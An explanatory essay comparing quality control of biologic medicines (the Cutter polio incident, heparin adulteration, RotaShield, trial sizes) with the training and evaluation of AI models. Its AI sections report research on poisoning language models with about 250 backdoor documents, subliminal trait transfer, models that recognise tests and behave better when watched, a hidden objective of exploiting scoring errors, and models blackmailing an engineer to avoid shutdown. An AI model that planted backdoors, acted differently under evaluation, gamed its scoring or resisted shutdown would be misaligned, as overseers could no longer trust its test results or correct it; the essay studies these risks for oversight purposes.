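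However, a contaminated bank can contaminate every batch. In 2010, academic researchers found DNA from a pig virus in Rotarix, a vaccine against a severe diarrhoeal disease of infants. GlaxoSmithKline, the manufacturer, traced it to the working cell bank and the virus seed, so the DNA had been in the vaccine since early in its development. The pig virus is not known to make people ill, and within two months FDA lifted its advice to stop using Rotarix.

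Raw materials, especially enzymes and serum from animals, can also bring in contaminants. Companies approve their suppliers and quarantine each delivery until they have checked its identity and purity. These checks can miss contaminants they weren't designed to detect, as manufacturers of the blood thinner heparin discovered in 2008.

### Running the process within limits

Critical process parameters are the settings of a production run, such as the temperature and acidity of the tank, that change important properties of the product if they vary. Sensors record them throughout the run, and staff take samples at fixed points to count the cells, measure the protein and look for contamination. Staff can then correct or stop a failing batch before it goes further.

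FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) calls for special attention to these controls when a company cannot fully characterise its product, or when testers cannot easily measure the property that matters. FDA gives viruses as one example of the second case. Animal cells can carry viruses, and no practical test of a finished antibody could show that fewer than one dose in a million contains a virus.

Companies deal with this by testing the purification steps. In the laboratory, they add a large, known amount of virus to a small copy of each step and measure how much survives. Suppose an acid bath leaves one virus particle in 10,000, a fine filter also leaves one in 10,000, and a third step leaves one in 100. Together they leave:

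1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 billion

The company then has to show that every production run kept to the conditions of the laboratory study, for instance that the bath was acidic enough for long enough. The multiplication is also valid only if the steps work independently. Particles that survive the acid because they are clumped together may survive a later step for the same reason.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) lets a company propose a "design space", the combinations of materials and production settings that it has shown to give a good product. Once regulators approve the design space, the company can change its materials and settings within it without asking again. Moving outside it normally requires a new approval.

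A design space is more than a list of safe ranges, because settings interact. Suppose no more than 2 per cent of the protein in a tank may clump together, and experiments show that:

clumped share (%) = 1 + 0.5 × (temperature − 36) + 5 × (pH − 6.9)

At pH 6.9, the company can raise the temperature to 38 °C and stay within the limit. At 36 °C, it can raise the pH to 7.1. But if it does both, the clumped share reaches 3 per cent. Experiments that vary one setting at a time would not reveal the problem. A company that maps its design space in small tanks must also justify applying it to large ones.

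### The Cutter incident

The polio vaccine that Jonas Salk developed contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Salk's theory was that the live virus would fall by the same proportion in each interval of time. Suppose a millilitre starts with a million live particles and formaldehyde kills 90 per cent of them every 12 hours. After *t* days the number left is:

1,000,000 × 10^(−2*t*)

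That gives one particle per one-millilitre dose after three days and one per million doses after six. Laboratories could measure the decline only while their samples still contained live virus, so they had to extrapolate beyond their measurements to conclude that the finished vaccine was safe.

There were early signs that the line was unreliable. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six experimental lots that the government tested in 1954 contained live virus, and two more failed their manufacturers' own tests. The organisers of that year's field trial had already arranged for the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories to each test every lot. They used vaccine only from the two largest producers, to reduce variation. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, had made vaccine that passed the tests,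 but no child in the trial received it.

Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had analysed the results for the organisers, announced on 12 April 1955 that the trial had succeeded. The government licensed six companies, including Cutter, the same day. It released most of the commercial lots after reviewing the companies' paperwork. Government scientists had finished their own cell-culture tests on only about half of the lots and monkey tests on six.

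On 25 April, officials heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. On 27 April, the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour.

One month later, the Public Health Service had counted 69 polio cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000. It had counted 44 cases among nearly five million people who had received other companies' vaccines, less than one per 100,000. In 43 of 55 paralytic Cutter cases with complete records, the paralysis began in the injected limb. Vaccinated children had also passed the virus on to parents and siblings.

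The official investigation later counted 79 cases among vaccinated children and 90 among their contacts, Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported. Six of Cutter's 17 lots were responsible, and laboratories found live virus in three of them. Most people with poliovirus never fall ill, so the number infected can only be estimated. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 deaths. Other accounts put the number paralysed or permanently disabled at about 200.

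Investigators never established exactly why live virus survived at Cutter. The usual explanation is that formaldehyde did not fully penetrate clumps and debris containing some of the virus particles, so the decline in live virus slowed instead of continuing as predicted. Other companies had the same problem. When the Public Health Service examined all the manufacturers' records, it found that live virus had often turned up after the process should have finished. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process among several causes.

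Tests on finished lots missed the virus partly because the samples were small. Suppose one dose in 1,000 contains live virus and a laboratory tests the equivalent of 500 doses. The chance that the sample contains no live virus is:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The lot would pass more often than not, and 100,000 doses from it would include about 100 with live virus. The tests were also insensitive, particularly the one in monkeys.

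A worse gap in the paperwork was that companies had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so reviewers learned nothing about lots that had failed. They couldn't distinguish a lot that passed after several failures from one in an unbroken series of passes, although the first is much more suspicious.

The government suspended vaccination in May and changed the rules before the vaccine returned. Companies had to test larger and more uniform samples at two critical points, including vaccine from the final containers. Government scientists also moved into the factories. The Public Health Service now relied mainly on tests during production and wrote that the final test was "in no sense a substitute" for them. Later rules required consistent results across consecutive batches. If a batch contained live virus, the failure also counted against the neighbouring batches, so a company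 could no longer simply discard it and submit the next one.

### Repeated runs, records and inspections

Regulators now expect this kind of consistency from drug makers generally. Process validation means showing with data that a process can reliably produce a good product. For many years, companies usually did this by making three good full-scale batches in a row. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that this leaves the chance of success for later batches unknown. A process that fails one time in five still produces three good batches in a row about half the time, since 0.8³ = 0.51.

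FDA's 2011 guidance divides process validation into three stages. The company first studies how materials and settings affect the product. It then makes full-scale batches with its usual staff and equipment, takes more samples than normal and judges the results by criteria written in advance. FDA asks companies not to exclude any results without a documented scientific reason, so that failed batches cannot be left out of the record as they were before the Cutter incident. In the third stage, which lasts as long as the product is on sale, statisticians look for gradual changes from batch to batch.

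Every batch also has its own record of the cells and raw materials that went into it, the equipment used, the readings taken and any departure from the plan. A quality unit reviews the record before release, and government inspectors can check it against what they find in the factory. In St. Louis in 1901, such a review would have shown that the September antitoxin had never been tested on guinea pigs.

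### The same controls in AI training

Most of these controls have a counterpart in the training of an AI model:

| Biologic | AI model |
|---|---|
| Cell bank or seed lot | Stored copies of the training data and the starting weights |
| Raw-material checks | Records of where data came from, and screening before use |
| Critical process parameters | Step size, mixture and order of the data, scoring rules |
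| In-process tests | Error measurements and evaluations during training |
| Batch record | Training log, including restarts and abandoned runs |
| Secure storage and inspection | Access controls, file fingerprints and outside audits |

AI models are easier to store unchanged than biological material, because a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) does not mutate. Software can compute a short fingerprint of the file that would change if even one digit of a weight changed, so a developer can prove that the model it released is the one it tested. But the fingerprint cannot show that the model was sound, and someone with access could alter the data or training code before the developer computes the fingerprint. Developers therefore need to restrict who can change these files and log every change.

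The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to give this information to the authorities on request. An inspector would also need records of failures, for the same reason as in 1955. Suppose a flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of passing its evaluations by luck. If a developer trains ten flawed versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A regulator who saw only the results for a version that passed would have no reason to doubt them.

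### Harmful data that passes screening

Developers screen their data with software that removes documents with visible problems, such as instructions for making a weapon. Experiments have shown several ways harmful data can get past this screening.

An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They tried to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, by adding 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which the phrase was followed by gibberish. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times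 as much clean text as the smallest.

A limit on the proportion of bad data, like the limits drug makers set on impurities, would therefore be misleading. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. With a limit of 0.001 per cent, the smallest model's dataset would have failed and the largest model's would have passed, although both produced a backdoor.

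Spot checks would not help much either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contained roughly 155 million documents. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding any poisoned ones. A filter could have caught this attack, since gibberish is easy to recognise. But attackers could choose a less obvious behaviour, and the study found a similar pattern when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The study did not include models as large as today's leading ones.

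Some harmful data contains nothing that a reader would recognise as harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When the animal was the owl, the student named it as its favourite in about 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

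Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, a preference for wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent with one LoRA setting, but only to 13 per cent when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. This is reassuring about large training runs, which normally adjust every weight, but less so about later fine-tuning, because LoRA is popular and developers often keep the same opening instruction.

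Even adding clean data can make a model more likely to pick up an unwanted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that always answered in German to write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, a new student answered 72 per cent of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it did not.

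Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, training tends to link German with number tasks, though the link does not show in ordinary conversation. On their account, the clean lists break that link because they contain the same task without any trace of German, which leaves only the name to explain the difference.

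The researchers found a smaller effect with a more serious trait. They fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a scoring rule, with an instruction to do so. When they added clean examples, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent under that instruction and stayed the same under a normal one. The language-model experiments all used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' criticism might apply to some of them. But the researchers also found the effect in a small image classifier with all its weights trained.

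These results make it hard to define a design space for training data. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the model answered in German 59 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, but never when none or all of them were. A developer who tested only the two extremes would have wrongly concluded that every mixture was safe. Screening each dataset separately can miss the same problem, so developers also need to test models trained on the final mixture. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

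### One training run, copied exactly

A drug company makes a new batch every few days or weeks, but an AI developer usually trains a leading model in full only once, because repeating the training would cost too much. The developer then copies the weights exactly.

Drug regulators need a reliable production process mainly because they have to draw conclusions about untested batches from tested ones. Copies of an AI model don't vary as batches do, because they all have the same weights. The developer can therefore test one copy as thoroughly as it likes and apply the results to all of them, as long as they run with the same instructions and software. But any fault in the weights, such as a backdoor, would also be in every copy. The fault in Cutter's vaccine was less widespread, since the vaccine went to about 8 per cent of the people vaccinated that spring and most of its lots were probably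 safe.

With only a single run, developers also can't validate the training process by repeating it. Testing a finished model many times shows how that model behaves, but not whether the same process would reliably produce a safe one. Random choices, such as the order of the training examples, can make a large difference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same language model 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On questions about whether a sentence stays true when its subject and object are swapped, their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

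Evidence from the poisoning studies is more mixed. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 combinations of model size, data and poison three times, and 250 poisoned documents worked reliably. Clarke and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in repeated experiments, but the height and position of the peak varied. All these models are small by current standards, and nobody has published comparable repeated runs for a leading model.

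Run-to-run differences matter less if evaluations can measure the harm directly, because the developer can test the model it has. They matter more for harms that evaluations may miss, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A regulator would then have to rely on the production process, as regulators do for viral contamination in antibody drugs, but a process that has run only once provides little evidence.

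Among medicines, cell and gene therapies come closest to this situation. Some have so few patients that the manufacturer cannot make many batches. FDA's *Flexible Requirements for Cell and Gene Therapies to Advance Innovation* (2026) confirms that manufacturers of these therapies do not have to supply three validation batches. They can justify a smaller number by showing how well they understand the process, and can sometimes release a batch before validation is complete. In its 2011 guidance, FDA expected such early releases to be rare and wanted companies to monitor the released batches closely. An AI developer could ask for similar treatment but would have a weaker case, because it knows much less about how its materials and settings affect the result.

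Small-scale experiments could provide some of that missing knowledge. As in the virus-removal studies, a developer could add a known number of poisoned documents to the training data for several small models, then measure how many its filters remove and whether a backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this might work for simple backdoors, since about the same number of documents was enough to create one at every model size they tried. The developer would still have to show that the results hold for a much larger model, as a drug company does when it moves from a small tank to a large one.

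## Testing a product that cannot be fully described

Process control makes batches alike, but companies still have to test the product. This is straightforward for aspirin because every molecule is the same, and a chemist can identify the substance and weigh it. No set of measurements completely describes an antibody, let alone a vaccine made from whole bacteria. Companies test such products at two levels.

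### Specification and characterisation

A specification is the short list of tests that every batch must pass before release, with the limits for each. For an antibody, it might cover identity, the amount of protein, the share of protein that has clumped, bacterial toxins and potency. Staff run these tests on every batch, so the tests have to be quick and give the same result whoever runs them.

Characterisation is the much wider study of what a product is and does. Scientists work out how the protein folds, map its sugars, measure how tightly it binds its target and try to identify every impurity. A company does this for approval and repeats some or all of it after major changes. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005) suggests studying the same property with several methods based on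 different physical or biological principles, since one may detect a difference that another misses. The agency expects companies to formally validate their release tests, but methods used only for characterisation just have to be scientifically sound and reliable. It also warns that release tests alone are usually not enough to judge a changed process.

Regulators need specifications as well as characterisation because characterisation is too slow and expensive to repeat on every batch. Checking a batch against a specification is fast, but it can only catch faults that somebody expected when choosing the tests, and companies rely on characterisation to choose those tests.

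The limits in a specification can also be misleading. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, complains in its *Position paper on ICH Q6 specifications* (2023) that companies and regulators derive most limits from the statistics of past batches and often tighten them as more batches come in. Suppose clumped protein averages 1 per cent in the first batches, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be 1.3 per cent, so a batch with 1.5 per cent would fail even if trial patients had safely received batches with 2 per cent. The criticism is sound, although EFPIA's members would save money if limits were wider. A limit set this way detects a change in the process, but it takes clinical evidence to show whether the change matters to patients.

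### Measuring strength against a standard

The older whooping cough vaccine consists of killed bacteria. Each dose contains many different molecules, and the vaccine's developers did not know which of them protected children, so they could not measure its strength chemically. In the 1940s, Pearl Kendrick and her colleagues in Michigan developed a way to test its strength in mice. Laboratory staff give groups of mice different doses of the vaccine, wait about two weeks, inject live whooping cough bacteria into the mice's brains and count the survivors.

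The number of survivors also depends on the strain of mouse and the strength of the injected bacteria, so the laboratory tests a reference standard at the same time. This is a stored vaccine to which an official body has assigned a number of units. Suppose half the mice survive after receiving 0.2 units of the standard, and half survive after receiving one-fortieth of a human dose of the new vaccine. One-fortieth of a dose is then worth 0.2 units, and a full dose contains:

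0.2 × 40 = 8 units

If the mice were frailer and needed twice as much of both vaccines, the figures would be 0.4 units and one-twentieth of a dose, and the answer would still be 8. This comparison works only if the new vaccine behaves like a stronger or weaker version of the standard. Statisticians therefore check that survival rises with dose at the same rate for both. If it does not, the ratio between the two vaccines varies with the dose and cannot be given as a single number.

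The groups of mice are small, so the result is imprecise. Suppose one test has a standard error of 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The 95 per cent interval around 8 units is:

8 ÷ 10^(1.96 × 0.15) to 8 × 10^(1.96 × 0.15) = 4.1 to 15.7 units

Averaging four independent tests would narrow the range to between 5.7 and 11.2. The World Health Organization's minimum is 4 units per dose. A batch that really contained 3.2 units would have about a 26 per cent chance of reaching 4 in a single test, and about a 60 per cent chance of passing within three attempts if the company could keep retesting. Laboratories that repeat the test therefore have to combine all the valid results.

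The mouse test uses a brain infection, but whooping cough infects children's airways, so evidence from children was needed to show that the test predicts protection. That evidence came from trials that Britain's Medical Research Council began in 1946. In the first series, 149 of 3,801 vaccinated children caught whooping cough, as did 687 of 3,757 in the comparison group. Some vaccines protected children much better than others. In 1956 the council compared those differences with laboratory results and found that the vaccines that did well in the mouse test were generally the ones that had protected children.

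The link does not extend to newer whooping cough vaccines, which contain a few purified proteins instead of whole bacteria. These vaccines protect children, but the original mouse test is a poor guide to their strength, so laboratories use other assays.

### A government laboratory checks the batch

For vaccines and some other biologics, many countries add a check called official batch release. The manufacturer sends samples and a summary of its production and test records to a government laboratory, which reviews the records and often repeats some of the tests. In the EU, one official laboratory does this for each batch, and other member states accept its certificate. FDA can also require samples and records before a batch goes on sale, but it relaxes the requirement for some products with a good history. The World Health Organization treats a review of the records as the minimum for batch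 release.

A government laboratory can catch a manufacturer's mistakes, and because it receives batches from several companies, it may notice a trend that no single company could see. But it mostly repeats tests from the specification. If an unsafe batch can pass those tests in the company's laboratory, it will probably pass them in the government's too.

### The heparin contamination of 2007 and 2008

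Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals give it to patients before dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from the lining of pig intestines. *Nebulised heparin as a treatment for lung diseases* notes that the FDA regulates it as an ordinary drug, while European regulators treat it as a biological product. Heparin is hard to describe chemically because it is a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in where they carry sulfate groups (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016, *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*).

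By 2008, more than half of the heparin products sold in the United States were made from Chinese raw material, according to *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. PBS (2008) cited a newspaper report that unregulated family workshops often did the first stage of processing.

On 7 January 2008, health officials in Missouri told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that children on dialysis had been having sudden allergic-type reactions since November. Within about two days, CDC suspected heparin from Baxter Healthcare. Investigators compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. NEJM Clinician reports that all 21 had used Baxter's heparin, compared with only one of the 23. Baxter first recalled nine lots and later widened the recall.

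The suspect heparin had passed its routine tests. In early February, FDA brought in outside scientists, who compared it with good heparin using more detailed methods. By late February they could tell contaminated samples from clean ones, but they did not yet know what the contaminant was. In mid-March, FDA identified it as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008), in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin*, described how they worked out its structure with several independent techniques and confirmed it by making the substance from chondroitin sulfate, a cheap natural product taken for arthritis.

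Adding extra sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate makes it slow clotting as heparin does. The altered substance costs nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. The main routine test for heparin measured only whether a sample slowed clotting enough. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, the test was based on the mistaken assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker. A sample with a fifth of its heparin replaced by an inactive sugar would have lost about a fifth of its strength and probably failed, but the altered chondroitin sulfate used as the adulterant made up much of the lost strength. Laboratories also tested for stray proteins, fats and DNA, but HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008) reports that they had no test for foreign sugars.

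FDA officials believed someone had added the substance to save money, but they never found the original source. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later laboratory study, concluded that the adulteration was deliberate and happened in the first steps of production, well before the heparin reached a company like Baxter.

### How many people died

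The number of deaths is uncertain. In April 2008, FDA cited 81 deaths. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* later listed 246 deaths of heparin patients between January 2007 and May 2008, including 149 with allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. In all of 2006, FDA had received 55 reports of deaths, only three with such symptoms.

Publicity explains part of the increase. FDA's list includes 51 deaths linked to events between January and October 2007, but the agency had received only eight of the reports on the list before 2008. Doctors and companies must have reported at least 43 of those 51 deaths in 2008 or later, most of them probably because of the publicity. The timing of the deaths is better evidence of real harm. The list includes 133 deaths for the three months from December to February, compared with about 14 at 2006's rate, and the monthly number fell sharply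 after the recalls.

Linking an individual death to the adulterant was much harder. FDA examined 94 death reports in detail and judged that heparin was a "probable or likely" cause of three. Even in those three, nobody had recorded the lot number, so FDA could not tell whether the heparin was contaminated. Many of the patients were already very ill. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* attributes more than 100 deaths in North America to the contamination. That is plausible, but FDA could not establish it. Millions of Americans probably received the adulterant, according to *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014), so most recipients probably had no severe reaction.

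### The tests added since

The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets the country's drug standards, revised its heparin tests in three stages between 2008 and 2014. The main tests now compare with the old one as follows:

| Test | What it measures | How the adulterant shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Old clotting test | Whether the sample slows clotting | It doesn't, because it slows clotting too |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Signals from the atoms in the sugar chains | A signal that pure heparin lacks |
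| Anion-exchange chromatography | How strongly the chains bind to a charged column | A separate peak, at levels down to 0.1 per cent |
| New potency test | Heparin's effect on two clotting factors through the protein antithrombin | It no longer passes for heparin's own activity |

Nuclear magnetic resonance was originally used to characterise substances, and factory technicians had little experience with it, so experts simplified it for routine use. Technicians look for five groups of signals that heparin should produce, then check several regions of the spectrum where pure heparin produces none. A signal in one of those regions suggests an impurity, even if nobody knows what it is, whereas the old tests for proteins, fats and DNA could find only those substances.

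FDA also began reviewing test data on every batch of heparin before accepting a shipment. Szajek and colleagues do not expect another contaminant to get past the new tests, but they admit that relying on a potency test is riskier than relying on the specific chemical tests available for synthetic drugs.

### Benchmarks as specifications

AI developers report most of their results as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many safety evaluations work similarly. For example, a tester might send a model 500 dangerous requests and count the refusals. Such tests are quick to repeat, and their results are easy to compare between models, so they can serve as a specification. Like a specification, however, they do not cover behaviour that nobody thought to test.

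The closest thing to characterisation for an AI model is an audit, in which testers look for any bad behaviour and change their approach as they learn more. Audits can include long conversations, attempts to get round safeguards, and interpretability research.

Benchmarks have rarely been validated by anything like the British whooping cough trials. A score on a medical exam, for example, shows whether a model can answer exam questions. To find out whether higher-scoring models also give patients better advice, researchers would have to compare models with different scores in real use. Bean and colleagues found a more basic weakness when they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

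A single score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86 per cent.

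Some of a fall like this is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97^4). But users of an automated system often need every step to be right, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them. Neither figure estimates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Most of the errors involved images.

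### Training to the test

A developer can also improve a score without improving much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

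But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The heparin adulterant similarly made a problem harder to detect with the clotting test, although in that case somebody probably intended to deceive.

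A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. The researchers needed about one twenty-eighth as much of this material to match the best result from the near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. They caution that the audit covers a limited number of failures and cannot rule out others.

An outside examiner who sees only the final score cannot distinguish the two kinds of training. The examiner would need to know what the developer trained on, or use tests that the developer has never seen. Government laboratories could keep such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute already examines some models before release, by agreement with their developers. A batch-release laboratory can safely publish its methods for testing vaccines, but a laboratory that published its tests for AI models would soon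 have to write new ones, because developers could train their models on them.

### Models that recognise a test

A vial of heparin has the same contents in a laboratory as in a hospital, but a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The clues may include an implausibly tidy company described in the prompt, or an email that reveals a secret at just the right moment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave several models records of conversations, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report* published in February 2026 warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

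Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence of this in 2025. The models they tested were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test.

More testing does not solve this problem. With the mouse assay, repeated tests bring the average closer to the vaccine's true strength. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate will be:

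0.2 × 5 per cent = 1 per cent

Ten thousand tests would produce a very precise estimate of 1 per cent, and it would still be wrong.

The nearest precedent for an AI model that behaves differently when tested is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software, and researchers later found the code. An AI model could develop similar behaviour during training without anyone intending it or writing code for it that researchers could find.

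### Looking inside the model

AI developers have options that drug companies lack. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one detail of the situation each time. When Kutasov and colleagues did this with a test in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Developers can also replay real conversations, with users' permission, so that a test looks much like ordinary use.

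Interpretability researchers can also find patterns of internal activity that appear when a model processes text about being tested, then suppress those patterns while it runs. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising the tests had made its results look better. A drug company has no comparable way to check whether its laboratory conditions have distorted a result.

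Internal access can also help auditors find a problem they were not told about. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and searching the training data helped them, as did studying the model's internals.

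Current interpretability methods only partly support the developers' reply. A pattern that researchers label "test recognition" may capture some of the ways a model recognises a test and miss others, and suppressing it may disturb unrelated behaviour. No one knows how large a hidden problem must be for these methods to find it. Chemists know that chromatography detects the heparin adulterant at 0.1 per cent because they have tested it on samples containing known amounts. Interpretability researchers could similarly plant flaws in many models and count how many they find, but they would also have to show that planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident. For now, a suspicious pattern inside a model is a good reason to investigate further, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

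## How large a trial must be to find a rare harm

Some harms appear only when people use a product, so companies follow laboratory tests with trials in volunteers. Most new vaccines reach the market after trials in about 5,000 to 10,000 people (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). A trial of that size can easily miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000. If every American baby then received the vaccine, about 400 a year would suffer that harm.

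### The rule of three

Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect. If each person's risk is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the risk at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

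*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The approximation works when there are more than about 30 patients.

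The same reasoning gives the chance that a trial will include at least one case. For a harm that affects one person in 10,000 and a trial of 10,000 people, it is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

More than a third of such trials would therefore see nothing. A 95 per cent chance of seeing one case takes 30,000 people.

One case proves little if people also get the illness without the drug. Researchers then need a comparison group, and the numbers rise steeply. If the normal risk during the trial is *b* and the drug adds *d*, a trial has about an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference when:

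people in each group ≈ 7.84 × (2*b* + *d*) / *d*²

For an illness that normally affects 1.4 people in 10,000 over the course of a trial, this gives:

| Extra risk from the drug | People who must take it for a 95 per cent chance of one extra case | People needed in each group to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 23 million |

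### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. FDA licensed the first American vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998.

Researchers had already seen a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 given a placebo, across 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

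The rate of intussusception was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but six cases are weak evidence that the vaccine raised the risk. Vaccinated infants made up 68 per cent of those studied, so even if the vaccine were harmless, there would be about a 39 per cent chance of at least five of the six cases occurring in that group. Wyeth listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after approval.

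By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, as described in CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Eight of the infants needed surgery, and all 15 recovered. The number of reports was not alarming in itself. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the condition normally affected about 51 in 100,000 infants a year, so the number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was:

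1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15

For the same period, CDC had received reports of only 11 cases that began within a week of a dose, but a later study estimated that only 47 per cent of cases had reached the reporting system. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination.

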